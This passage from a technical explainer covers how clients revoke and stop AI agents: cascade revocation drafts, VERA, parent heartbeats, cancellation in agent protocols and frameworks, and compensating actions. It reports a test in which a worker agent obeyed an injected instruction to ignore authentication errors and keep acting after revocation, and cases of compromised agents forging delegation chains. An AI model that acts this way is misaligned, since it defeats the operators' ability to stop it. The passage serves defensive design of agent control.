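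The exchange can also make sub-agents hard to find. Under the standard, a delegation token names both the user and the agent acting for them, while an impersonation token names only the user. If the purchasing agent's sub-agents all have impersonation tokens, the supplier's records may show only the client, so the client can't tell from them how many agents to stop.

### Cascade revocation

Cascade revocation uses a single command to withdraw an agent's credentials and all those derived from them. It can work only if someone has recorded which credential came from which.

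Several proposals have appeared on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. The two below are individual drafts, submitted by their authors and not endorsed by the IETF. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months unless its authors renew it.

Chen and Su of China Mobile complain that under the existing revocation standard "downstream sub-agent tokens remain valid" after someone revokes the agent above them. Their draft would let a client name an agent instead of a token and choose how far down the chain the revocation goes. A depth of 0 covers only the named agent, and −1 covers every agent below it. The server would reply with a list of the agents it had cut off, the number of tokens it had revoked and any failures, instead of only a success code.

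The draft specifies the request and the reply in detail but doesn't explain how the server finds the sub-agents. Its security section contains only "TBD". This is a serious gap, since anyone who gained permission to send these requests could shut down a whole tree of agents at once. The draft dates from April 2026 and was set to expire on 29 October.

Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, proposes a fuller design in which a delegation server keeps the real credentials and gives each agent a token that works only at that server. To place an order, an agent sends the request to the server, which checks the agent's token, places the order with the real credential and returns the result. Sub-agents get their tokens from the same server, so it has a record of the whole tree of agents and can refuse requests from any part of it.

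After a revocation, the server would have to invalidate the named token within one second and all tokens below it within five seconds. Sweeney also recommends chains of no more than five links and tokens that last 15 minutes. These limits contain the damage if a revocation fails.

Sweeney's draft criticises existing standards because none provides "sub-second cascading revocation for a delegation tree", but its own five-second limit for sub-agents wouldn't meet that test either. The draft states both times as requirements and reports no measurements. Five seconds would still be much faster than an hour.

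In this design, every request has to pass through the delegation server, so an outage there stops all the agents, and a break-in could expose all the credentials. Sweeney contrasts this design with Niyikiza's tokens, which agents can narrow without any server. Niyikiza's approach keeps working when the issuer is offline, but it lacks the central record that makes a fast cascade possible.

Another draft on the IETF's website would put the delegation history inside the token itself, which helps only if that history is accurate. Sweeney describes a flaw, disclosed to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026, in which a compromised agent combines tokens from two unrelated tasks and the authorization server then signs a token showing a chain of delegation that never happened. A cascading revocation that followed this record could miss agents that should be cut off and cut off others by mistake.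 Sweeney proposes that the delegation server sign a receipt for every link in the chain.

None of these proposals reaches an independent credential, because its issuer has no record that the parent had anything to do with it.

### Cutting off a sub-agent that another client still uses

A cascade can also revoke too much access. A sub-agent that specialises in one task may work for several clients, and if one of them leaves, the others still need it.

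Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for deciding who should lose access. They treat delegation as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each delegation is a link from a parent to a sub-agent. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of links leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as a client. If someone withdraws link *e* from graph *G*, the agents that should lose authority are

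lost(*e*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some chain reaches. The rule removes an agent only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn link.

Suppose a print shop and a school both subscribe to a database of freight rates. Each has its own purchasing agent, and both purchasing agents delegate to the same rate finder. The rate finder passes questions about distances to a mapping agent. The chains that give access to the database are:

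- print shop → print shop's purchasing agent → rate finder → mapping agent
- school → school's purchasing agent → rate finder → mapping agent

The print shop now withdraws its delegation to the rate finder. Before this, the chains reached the two purchasing agents, the rate finder and the mapping agent. They still reach all four because the school's chain is intact, so none of them should lose access to the database. A simple cascade would cut off the rate finder and everything below it, and the school's work would stop because of a decision the school had no part in.

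| Delegation to the rate finder withdrawn by | Who should lose access | What a simple cascade cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| Print shop only | Nobody | Rate finder and mapping agent |
| School only | Nobody | Rate finder and mapping agent |
| Both | Rate finder and mapping agent | Rate finder and mapping agent |

The print shop's withdrawal still matters, because VERA draws a separate graph for each permission. The rate finder might also have permission to book deliveries on the print shop's account, which it could have received only through the print shop's chain. It would lose that permission as soon as the print shop withdrew the link, but it could still look up rates for the school.

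If both clients leave, software that works out each withdrawal separately leaves the rate finder running with no client. Each calculation treats the other client as still connected, so neither identifies an agent that should lose access. To avoid this, the software has to remove both links before working out which agents are still connected. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Because those graphs were artificial, the result shows that the mistake is possible but doesn't measure how often companies would make it.

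Another test of VERA used workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for linking agents, and ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In all 320 withdrawals where the shared sub-agent had another parent, VERA kept it running, while a simple cascade cut it off.

The score of 320 to 0 is less impressive than it looks, because a cascade that ignores other parents will always cut off a shared agent, and VERA's rule exists to prevent that. Each combination was run 20 times, so the 320 withdrawals probably represent only about 16 different situations. The more useful finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations included a sub-agent with more than one parent, although the team designed the workflows itself.

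Cascades can also stop too early. If the mapping agent in the example belongs to another company, a cascade that covers only the rate finder's company won't reach it. In the LangGraph tests, 880 withdrawals should have cut off an agent in another company, but a cascade limited to one company did not reach that agent in any of them.

For VERA to work across companies, each parent's company signs its delegations, and each sub-agent's company signs a list of the delegations it has accepted. A service with these records can work out for itself which agents have lost authority. If someone leaves a delegation off the list to make an agent look disconnected, the service can detect the omission from the signatures. This assumes that the companies sign honest lists and that the revocation has reached the service. VERA relies on other systems to deliver revocations, so it doesn't shorten the revocation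 window.

The rule also assumes that one client's permission is enough. If a sub-agent needs approval from two managers, withdrawing either approval should stop it. Keeping the sub-agent running for the school is also a mistake when the sub-agent itself is the problem. If the print shop leaves because the rate finder has been leaking data, someone should revoke the rate finder's own credentials and warn the school.

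*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) suggests that when a compromise is suspected, credentials stay valid but agents in the affected branch are restricted in what they can do, while unrelated branches carry on. An alert about a sub-agent can also restrict the agent above it. If required security information is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request by default. The model would let the school keep working while someone investigates, but it needs every protected request to pass through a checkpoint that can refuse it. Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples, not a test of a running system.

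### Heartbeats from the parent

In Deochake's system, a sub-agent's credential is valid only while its parent keeps signing short messages called heartbeats. When the operator stops the parent, its sub-agents lose access automatically. Unlike most of the methods above, the system doesn't need someone to notify each service of the revocation or each service to check for it. The operator also doesn't need to know how many sub-agents there are or where they run.

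Distributed computer systems have long used a similar arrangement called a lease, which gives a program a right that expires unless someone renews it. A lease normally depends on a central server, but any service can check a heartbeat by itself.

With Deochake's recommended settings, the system works as follows.

1. The parent divides time into numbered blocks of ten seconds. In each block, it combines the block number with its public heartbeat key and signs the result with the matching private key. It sends this heartbeat, about 168 bytes, to its sub-agents.
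2. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat, using its own private key. It returns its signature, the heartbeat and its credential.
3. The service checks that the heartbeat is at most three blocks old and that the parent really signed it. It also checks that the credential ties this sub-agent to this parent, and that the sub-agent's own signature is valid. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

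The random number prevents anyone from recording a successful answer and reusing it. To make all these checks, the service needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it must have stored beforehand. Someone who steals a sub-agent's key has access only while the parent's heartbeats continue.

The parent can also cut off a single sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats, while the others keep running. If the network is working, the parent can send its sub-agents a special heartbeat that triggers an orderly shutdown.

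The longest time for which a sub-agent can keep working after its parent stops is

window ≤ *W* + *h* + *ε*

*W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* is the interval between heartbeats and *ε* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. If *W* is 30 seconds, *h* is 10 seconds and *ε* is 1 second, the bound is *W* + *h* + *ε* = 41 seconds.

The interval matters because the service measures a heartbeat's age in whole blocks. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 10:00:00 and stops immediately. The service accepts that heartbeat in its own block and the next three, until 10:00:40, or until 10:00:41 if the service's clock is one second slow. If the parent instead stops just before its next heartbeat is due at 10:00:10, the service accepts the last one for only about 30 more seconds. The window after the parent stops is usually between 30 and 40 seconds.

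A slow clock is more dangerous than a fast one. If the service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the window grows to 70 seconds, while a fast clock makes the service refuse heartbeats too early.

In a tree with several levels, the service has to check signatures for each level above the agent. If it checked only the immediate parent, a middle agent that was still running could keep its sub-agents going after the top agent had stopped.

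### What happened when the parent stopped

Deochake tested the system with five worker agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and made a steady stream of tool calls. In two versions of the test, Deochake then killed the orchestrator, the parent agent that coordinates the workers. The second version used shorter settings than recommended, with a bound of 20 seconds.

| | Ordinary one-hour tokens | Heartbeats |
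|---|---|---|
| Calls after the orchestrator stopped | 175 | 48 |
| Time over which the workers made them | 44.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Calls per second | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| What followed | Tokens still valid for 3,555 seconds | No further calls succeeded |

The workers were equally fast in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from how long their access lasted. At the rate that produced the 175 calls, the workers with ordinary tokens could have made about 14,000 before the hour was up.

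But nobody revoked the workers' ordinary tokens in this test. It compares heartbeats with a client that stops the orchestrator and forgets the workers. That mistake is realistic, but a client with a working cascade would have allowed far fewer than 175 calls.

A second test used a tree of 49 agents: one at the top, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the top agent stopped, services denied all 48 others within 16 seconds, inside the same 20-second bound. The agents at the bottom took no longer to lose access than those near the top. If the delay added up at each level, deep trees would be much harder to stop.

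In a smaller test with three levels, a sub-agent's sub-agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, exceeding the 8-second bound. Deochake counts this as a pass. The extra 0.16 seconds may only reflect how often the test checked for a refusal, but the result is strictly a miss because a bound is supposed to hold every time.

In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going, and the model obeyed it both with and without heartbeats. When the only protection was safety rules in the agent's own software, the worker made 20 successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it made ten attempts after the window had closed, and all of them failed.

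The scheme adds little delay. Five typical software tasks took 0.71% longer with heartbeats, because the checks take milliseconds while the language model takes seconds. The checks don't depend on which model the agents use, so the age of GPT-4o-mini matters less here than in a study of agents' behaviour. Deochake, who works for the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, ran the main performance tests on a single desktop-class computer. Delivering heartbeats across real data centres in several regions remains untested.

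### When a heartbeat gets lost

A service can't tell whether a parent agent has stopped or its heartbeats were lost in transit. It refuses the sub-agent in both cases, which is safe but can interrupt legitimate work.

Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals with the recommended settings. The last column shows the effect of sending each heartbeat by two separate routes.

| Heartbeats lost | Legitimate requests denied | Denied with two routes |
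|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.39% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 1.24% | Not reported |

These rates are low because a sub-agent normally has to miss four heartbeats in a row before a service refuses it. If each heartbeat has a 10% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing four in a row is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The simulated rate is 15 times as high, probably because a sub-agent that misses its first heartbeat at the start of the simulation has no earlier one to use. That would also explain why some requests failed at a loss rate of 1%, even though no sub-agent missed two heartbeats in a row. A system that runs for days would therefore probably deny a smaller share of requests than the table suggests, as long as losses are independent.

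Heartbeats are often lost in a row, because a broken connection blocks every one until someone repairs it. With these settings, all the parent's sub-agents stop after about 40 seconds. In another simulation, agents passed heartbeats on to one another. When each agent forwarded them to only three others, about 11% of requests failed however reliable the connections were, because some agents weren't connected to the rest. No requests failed when each agent forwarded heartbeats to five or more.

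An operator can make the system tolerate more lost heartbeats, but most ways of doing so slow the stop. Accepting heartbeats one interval older adds ten seconds to the window. The parent can also sign heartbeats in advance, which cuts the denial rate at 10% loss from 0.15% to 0.01%. But sub-agents that hold three future heartbeats could keep working for an extra 30 seconds after the parent stops, which would raise the 41-second bound to 71 seconds. Sending heartbeats by two routes improves tolerance without slowing the stop.

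### Where the "90 times" comes from

Deochake's main claim is that heartbeats make the window 90 times shorter than OAuth does. The figure comes from dividing the 3,600 seconds of a one-hour token by the 40-second window, and it leaves out clock error. It depends heavily on choosing a one-hour token that nobody revokes.

| Compared with | Window | Window divided by 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no revocation signal | 3,600 seconds | 90 |
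| Deleted Google API key, median in Leon's tests | About 960 seconds | 24 |
| Five-minute credential | 300 seconds | 7.5 |
| Token lookup, one-minute cache, ten-second propagation delay | 70 seconds | 1.75 |
| Token lookup, nothing stored, ten-second propagation delay | 10 seconds | 0.25 |

Heartbeats are 7.5 times as fast as a five-minute credential, which Deochake also uses as a baseline. They are four times slower than a service that looks up every token and stores nothing. However, a lookup helps only if someone has revoked the sub-agent's own token, so the last two rows assume the cascade works.

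In a test with a stolen sub-agent key, the thief lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation. Deochake reports a 295-fold reduction compared with a one-hour token, but dividing 3,600 seconds by 13.2 gives about 273.

The better argument for heartbeats is that they still work when a service loses contact with the authorization server. The service can't look up tokens or receive signals, but it can still check a heartbeat's age. Deochake says OAuth lookups let requests through in this situation, but that depends on the service. If it refuses them, it cuts off every agent, including those whose parents are running normally. Heartbeats let legitimate agents carry on if they can still reach their parents.

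### What heartbeats can't stop

The scheme depends on keeping the parent's private heartbeat key secret. A thief who copies it can produce valid heartbeats after the operator has shut the parent down. The operator then has to tell every service to reject the matching public key, which brings back the delivery problem that heartbeats were meant to avoid. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware that signs messages without releasing the key.

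Secure hardware doesn't help if the parent keeps running. A parent that has gone wrong can keep sending valid heartbeats until someone notices and stops it. Even then, a supervisor program may restart it and the heartbeats may resume, unless the operator blocks the restart or revokes the parent's key.

Services that don't check heartbeats are a bigger obstacle. Deochake suggests giving tokens in this scheme a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats control when access ends. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry would accept it for the full 24 hours, 24 times as long as an ordinary one-hour token. An operator can avoid this by issuing the long-lived tokens only for services that check heartbeats.

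### The invented case with a sub-agent

Suppose the purchasing agent exchanged its token at 09:50 for one that lasts an hour, and gave the new token to a sub-agent that compares prices and places orders. At 10:00 the client revokes the purchasing agent's token and stops the agent. Except where noted in the table, the ordering service checks tokens itself, without contacting the issuer.

| Arrangement | Sub-agent's last possible order |
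|---|---|
| Exchanged token, no cascade | 10:50 |
| Exchanged token that can't outlive the parent's | 10:40 |
| Delegation server that meets Sweeney's limits | 10:00:05 |
| Heartbeats, which the ordering service checks | 10:00:41 |
| 24-hour heartbeat token, at a service that ignores heartbeats | 09:50 the next day |

In the first row, the sub-agent can keep ordering for ten minutes after the purchasing agent's token would have expired, and the client may not know the sub-agent exists.

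None of these arrangements affects the vendor agent's key at the freight broker. The freelance buyer's freight firm has the same kind of key, but she phones the firm at 10:20 and ends its job, as her contract requires. To do the same, the purchasing agent would have to send the vendor agent a cancellation before shutting down, and it will do that only if its developer planned for it.

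## Work already under way when access is withdrawn

Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't stop actions that have already passed their last permission check, and a busy company usually has some of these under way. Suppose a bank accepts a purchasing agent's payment order at 09:59, and by 10:00 the client has revoked every credential that the agent and its sub-agents hold. The bank would still pay the supplier at 10:05, because it doesn't need the agent's permission again.

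### One payment, phase by phase

An action that involves another company usually has several phases, and that company may check the agent's credential at only one of them. The order varies, but a typical payment goes like this.

| Phase | What happens | Does the bank check the agent's credential? | What can still stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent decides to pay and prepares the order | No, it hasn't received anything yet | Ending the process or revoking the credential |
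| Accepted, 09:59 | The bank takes on the order | Yes | A recall, if the bank allows one |
| Queued | The order waits among other outgoing payments | Not normally | A recall |
| Reserved | The bank sets the money aside | Not normally | A recall |
| Committed | The bank sends the payment | Not normally | Nothing the client can do alone |
| Settled, 10:05 | The supplier has the money | No | Nothing, though the supplier may give a refund |

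If the client revokes the agent's credential while the agent is still preparing the payment order, the bank refuses the order when it arrives. Once the bank accepts the order, its own programs carry out the payment with the bank's credentials, so revoking the agent's credential then doesn't stop the payment.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places the commit point where a tool can no longer undo an action by itself, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. Zhu and Wang place it at the last permission check, after which the action needs no further approval. The two moments almost coincide for an email but may be minutes or days apart for a payment.

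Suppose the bank lets customers recall a payment until 10:03. From 09:59 until then, revoking the agent's credential does not stop the payment, but a recall still can. The bank will require a valid credential to accept the recall. If the agent's credential is the only one set up for payments, a client that revokes it first can no longer recall the payment. A separate login for the client avoids this.

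The bank could also check again, just before sending the money, whether anyone had withdrawn the agent's permission. If it checked whether the token was still valid instead, a payment that the agent scheduled on Monday for Friday would always fail, because a token that lasts an hour would have expired long before.

The bank could also move the commit point later by holding every payment from an agent for ten minutes. The order from 09:59 would then leave at 10:09, and the client would have nine minutes to recall it. Every genuine payment would also be ten minutes late, which hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days.

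### What a cancel command promises

Where revocation comes too late, a client can ask the receiver to cancel. How much the receiver promises depends on the protocol.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes how agents can hand tasks to one another without revealing how they work inside. It includes a cancel operation, but also defines an error for tasks that the receiving agent can't cancel. According to Google Cloud's *Method* page for the same operation, "If supported one should expect no more task updates". The work may continue after the updates stop, and the agent that sent the request can't look inside the other one to check.

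The Model Context Protocol has separate rules for short requests and long tasks. When a short request is cancelled, it recommends that the server stop processing, free its resources and send no response. If the server does this, the caller gets no reply showing whether the work finished just before the cancellation arrived.

Model Context Protocol has an extension for long tasks, which the Agentic AI Foundation recommends for jobs such as preparing reports and migrating databases. According to the protocol's *Tasks* document, a cancellation request "signals intent, and the server decides whether and when to honor it." The server has to acknowledge the request, but the task's status can stay at "working" afterward and later change to "completed".

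The calling program is allowed to delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking the status again. It could then lose track of a task that went on to finish. If the outcome matters, the program should keep the task's identifier and check until the task reaches a final status. Even "cancelled" means only that the task ended before completion, so an agent assigned to pay five invoices may already have paid three.

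These weak promises are reasonable, because a server may receive the request after the work has passed its commit point and so can't promise always to stop. But a protocol can still require a clear answer, so that a client whose request is refused can try something else. *CancelTask*, part of the developer documentation of the defence technology company Anduril, describes a system that cancels a task immediately if no agent has received it yet. Otherwise, the agent that has the task decides whether it can still cancel, and must either mark the task as ended or reply with a reason for refusing.

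### When the framework reports a stop too early

Cancellation can fail even within a single program. Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library that runs the model, calls the tools and offers commands to cancel a run or limit its time. In July 2026, Khan published tests of these commands in six open-source frameworks.

The tests used no language model, so the result depended only on the framework. Khan wrote small programs in which a tool added one line to a log, as a stand-in for sending an email or making a payment. The test cancelled the run, or let its time limit pass, while the tool was still working. If the line appeared after the framework had reported to the caller that the run was over, the framework had failed.

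How well a framework stopped work already under way often depended on the kind of tool. A blocking tool occupies a separate thread until it finishes. An interruptible tool regularly returns control to the framework, which can then stop it.

| Framework | Could the tool act after a reported cancellation? | Could the tool act after a reported timeout? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes if blocking, no if interruptible | Yes |
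| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes if blocking | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes if blocking, no if interruptible | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes if blocking, no if interruptible | No |
| CrewAI | Yes if blocking | No, but it reported the timeout only after the tool had acted |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. OpenAI's framework did not allow a time limit on blocking tools, which avoided the problem for them. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, had no equivalent of the interruptible Python tools, because JavaScript can't interrupt this kind of work once it has started.

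The same cancel command can therefore work for one tool and fail for another, and an operator who sees only "cancelled" can't tell whether the action stopped. A false report of cancellation can cause more trouble than the action that went ahead. A client that believes it has cancelled an order for 50 boxes of paper may order another 50 elsewhere and receive 100.

Khan considers late effects less serious than some other failures because each involves only an action already in progress. The tests show that late effects can happen but don't measure how often. Public bug reports provide some evidence from real use. In one, part of a LangGraph agent kept running after a cancellation, and in another, a LlamaIndex program ran to completion after being cancelled or timing out. Khan treats such reports as a minimum, since many users won't notice or report a late action.

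Companies can also run agents on Temporal, a system designed to keep long jobs running through crashes. When Khan cancelled a blocking tool there, the tool still acted if it hadn't been sending progress signals. If it had been sending them, it received the cancellation and took no further action. Temporal documents this behavior, so developers can plan for it.

Khan also found that approval steps, which should hold an action until a person decides, were unreliable in all five frameworks that had them.

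### A gate for every action

Khan's proposed remedy, SoundGate, is a program that runs outside the framework. A tool must get a release from SoundGate before it makes a payment or sends an email. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate rejects all further requests from that run, so a leftover thread may keep running but can't get a release.

The gate prevented the late effects in Khan's tests on all six frameworks. It also let agents complete customer service tasks from a public benchmark, refusing no legitimate changes and adding about a millisecond to each. Khan wrote both the tests and the gate, so these results need independent confirmation.

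The gate works only if every action must pass through it, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer adds a payment tool and forgets to connect it to the gate, that tool can still act after a cancellation. In Khan's strongest safeguard, the operating system blocks tools from reaching anything on the network except the gate. An unconnected tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach another service, so someone is likely to notice. Tools that can act through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

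The gate can't take back a request it has already released, either. If it released the payment request at 09:59, cancelling the run at 10:00 comes too late. It can block new calls, like the gateways in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but it can't control the bank's queue.

### Accounting for work at other companies

Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in September 2026, deals with work that has already reached other companies' systems. In their example, a worker program elsewhere can still turn a queued message and a reservation into a purchase after the cancellation has been acknowledged, the token revoked and the agent's process ended.

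The protocol closes this gap in four steps.

1. The system that grants permission records that the agent's current authority has ended. It issues no more credentials under that authority, but other services may still accept work that already has permission.
2. Every service that can still act puts up a barrier and refuses any action under the old authority that reaches it afterwards. It signs a receipt for each relevant action it accepted before the barrier.
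3. The services account for remaining tasks, reservations and timers, and for every message between them. Each message has a unique number and must have exactly one recorded ending: acceptance, refusal at a barrier or expiry.
4. A checker combines the services' signed reports and answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

Counting messages matters because two services can both be idle while a message is travelling between them, after the sender has finished its part and before the receiver has started. Both can correctly report that they have no work, even though the message will start some when it arrives. A checker that compares sent messages with recorded endings can detect the missing ending.

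The checker returns "not stopped" if it finds work that can still act, and "cannot tell" if evidence is missing or contradictory. Neither result changes to "stopped" just because time passes. If one provider stays offline, the client may never get a definite answer, but it won't be wrongly told that the work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang call the "stopped" state root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, such as the client's permission for its purchasing agent. In this state, nothing can take a new action under that grant, although the same services may still be working for other clients. If another client has independently authorised a shared task, the task can continue once it is explicitly switched to that client's permission.

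In the queue example, the reservation service refuses the purchase if the barrier reaches it before the worker does. If the worker gets there first, the purchase goes through and the service signs a receipt. The checker may still return "stopped" once everything else is accounted for, because that result means only that nothing more can start under the old authority. It doesn't mean that earlier actions have been reversed, so a client that receives it still has to read the receipts.

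Zhu and Wang registered the expected outcomes of 17 test cases, and their program matched all 17. A separate checking program confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the team had altered to test it. The program ran on a local ledger with no real providers, and its "actions" were harmless entries in a file.

The most useful cases compare three ways of stopping an action a worker had already scheduled. In all three, the worker acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to act anyway.

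| What the test did | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | The action went through both times |
| Cancelled the work and retired the authority | 1 | The action went through |
| Cancelled the work, retired the authority and put up a barrier | 2 | The service refused the action both times |

Because the worker and its action were the same throughout, the barrier explains the difference. This is good evidence that the program follows its design, but it can't show whether real banks or suppliers would put up barriers and sign receipts. Without their cooperation, the protocol would usually return "cannot tell".

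### When half a job is worse than a whole one

Cutting off an agent partway through a task can leave the client worse off than letting it finish or never starting the task. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each original after copying it. If the client cuts off the agent after 6,000, neither database is complete. A clerk looking for a customer has to search both, and a billing program that uses only one will miss thousands of people.

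Losing access can also interrupt a task with only two steps. If an agent orders paper but loses access before paying, the client owes money that no one has arranged to pay, whereas an agent that pays first and then loses access leaves the client having paid for paper that no one has ordered.

Faster revocation can make such splits more common. An agent usually has time to finish both steps in a 40-minute revocation window, even if the client wants it to stop, but a ten-second window makes it more likely to complete one and fail at the other.

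Within a single database, a developer can avoid leaving work half-finished by grouping changes into a transaction. The database then makes all the changes or, if interrupted, none of them. A bank and a paper supplier don't normally share a database, so a payment and an order need a different solution.

### Undoing the steps already taken

One solution is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in their 1987 paper *Sagas*, which Zhu and Wang cite. A saga is a long job that a developer has split into steps, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, each with a matching compensation, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the job stops after step *k*, the system carries out the compensations in reverse order:

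*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Suppose the purchasing agent has to reserve a delivery slot, order paper and then pay. If the client stops the agent after it orders the paper, the system cancels the order first and then releases the slot, so the supplier never holds an active order with no way to deliver it.

Compensation doesn't return things to how they were. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and a correction may help after someone has read an email but can't make them forget it. Some actions can't be compensated for at all, such as deleting a database and its backups. An agent should leave such steps until last, so that no later failure can make the client regret them.

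Compensation also requires permission. Zhu and Wang treat it as separate work that needs its own authority, because revocation doesn't trigger it automatically. The client can prepare by giving a separate clean-up program a credential that lets it cancel orders and release reservations but not place orders or pay.

The clean-up program, rather than the agent, should hold the cancel-only credential, because a compromised agent could use it to cancel genuine orders. The program also needs a reliable record of what the agent did, and should check each step with the service concerned. Otherwise it might request a refund for a payment that never went through, or overlook one that settled a minute after the agent was stopped.

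### Letting the work finish

The other solution is draining, in which the agent accepts no new work, finishes what it has begun, and then loses its access. This avoids half-finished jobs, but it delays the stop until the work is done.

Let *L* be the expected damage per minute if the agent continues, *d* the number of minutes it needs to finish and *H* the cost of leaving the job half done. Draining is worthwhile if

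*L* × *d* < *H*

If the database migration needs five more minutes and repairing a half-finished one would cost $2,000, letting the agent finish makes sense as long as it is likely to do less than $400 of damage a minute. An agent being retired because the project is over does almost no damage, so the client should let it finish. An agent sending customer records to a stranger may do far more, so the client should cut it off and pay for the repair.

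The client often won't know *L*, especially in the first minutes after an alert. It also can't rely on a faulty agent to report accurately when it has finished. A fixed deadline limits both problems. The client might restrict the agent to its current task for ten minutes, then revoke its credentials whether or not it has finished. The revocation window still adds to those ten minutes.

Deciding whether to stop an agent mid-task is easier if the task is designed to be interrupted. If the agent copies records in batches of 100 and deletes nothing from the old database until the new one is complete, the client can stop it at any time during the copying. The old database stays usable, and the client loses only the copying work. An agent could also prepare an order and its payment as drafts and submit them together at the end. This shortens the period in which an interruption does harm, but can't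 eliminate that period when the order and payment go to different companies.

### Making the site safe before leaving

A building crew that makes the site safe before leaving combines draining with compensation. The electrician finishes connecting a cable, and the roofer covers a hole that she will no longer repair. Both need to stay on the site for a while, just as a clean-up program needs credentials after the agent has lost its own.

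A saga has compensations only for the steps its developer foresaw, so an unexpected combination of tools can leave effects that the saga doesn't reverse but a person would have noticed. The client has little reason to trust the judgement of an agent it has just stopped for making mistakes, but a different agent or a person could read the log and propose the clean-up.

A program with the right permissions can cancel 200 orders in seconds, while a buyer would need hours of phone calls. The program can also test its compensating actions in advance, whereas a building crew rarely rehearses leaving a site. For routine work with a complete log, an agent's unfinished work may therefore be easier to clear up than a person's.

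### The invented case at 10:05

Suppose the 09:59 payment was an advance for paper that the purchasing agent was due to order at 10:01. The client revokes the agent's token at 10:00, and the supplier's ordering service refuses it without the usual delay. The agent can't place the order, but the bank still sends the money, and the supplier receives it at 10:05 with no order for the paper.

If the bank accepts recalls until 10:03, the client can stop the payment, provided the client has its own login and learns of the payment within three minutes. If the bank treats accepted payments as final, the commit point was 09:59, and the client has to ask the supplier for a refund or place the order itself.

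With the freelance buyer, the money arrives at the same time because she doesn't read the stop-work order until 10:20. She ordered the paper by telephone at 10:01, so the client at least has an order to match its payment. When she replies, she can tell the client about the payment and the order, and she can ask the supplier whether it will cancel the order and refund the payment. After stopping the agent, the client has to use the agent's log to connect the payment to the missing order.

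## Vendor agents that run on someone else's systems

The vendor agent may still be booking deliveries at the freight broker after the client has stopped its own purchasing agent, because the vendor agent runs on the vendor's machines and uses a key that the broker issued to the vendor. The sixth premise, that the client controls the credentials that matter, is false for that key, though the client controls some other things the vendor agent needs.

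### What the client can cut alone

| What keeps the work going | Who can end it | What the client can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A token or key that the client issued | Client | Revoke it |
| Traffic into the client's network | Client | Block it |
| Future payments to the vendor | Client | Withhold them, though it may still owe them |
| The vendor agent's program | Vendor | Ask the vendor to end it |
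| Copies of the client's data | Vendor, and anyone it gave them to | Ask for their deletion |
| The vendor's key at the freight broker | Vendor or broker | Tell the broker that the agent no longer acts for it |
| The vendor's own suppliers | Vendor | Ask the vendor to pass on the order |

Cutting off an agent's access doesn't stop it from using data it has already copied. In late August 2025 Salesforce, which stores sales and support records for other businesses, disconnected Salesloft, a maker of software for sales teams. According to the *Trust Center*, the notice page of the now-merged Clari/Salesloft, Salesloft's AI agents kept working with the data they had already copied. Most customers were probably glad, since there was no sign that the agents had done anything wrong. A customer that wanted them to stop would have had to ask Salesloft.

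Withholding payment is a slow way to stop a vendor's agent. If the vendor invoices monthly, the agent could keep working for weeks before the vendor notices that the client has stopped paying.

Telling the freight broker is quicker, and under the common-law rule on good faith it also makes it harder for the broker to hold the client to later bookings. The vendor's key still works afterwards, so the broker also has to set its booking system to refuse orders in the client's name.

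### Results can stop while the work goes on

The Agent2Agent protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The client's agent can see the tasks it sent, the status updates and the results, but not the other agent's memory, plans or tools. This opacity can protect a vendor's trade secrets, such as its instructions to the agent, and keep one customer from seeing another's data. It also lets two agents work together even if their designs are very different.

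As a result, almost everything the client knows about the vendor agent's work comes from the agent's own messages. If the client closes the connection, the messages stop, and the client can't tell whether the agent has quit or is still booking lorries. Zhu and Wang show that nobody can certify that a service has stopped if it offers no way to query its state, no barrier against further actions, no expiry and no final receipt.

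A vendor could provide that evidence without revealing its agent's instructions or how the agent works, because the evidence only has to show what the agent can still do. For example, the vendor could give every task an expiry time, or pass on the freight broker's confirmation that it has deleted the key.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

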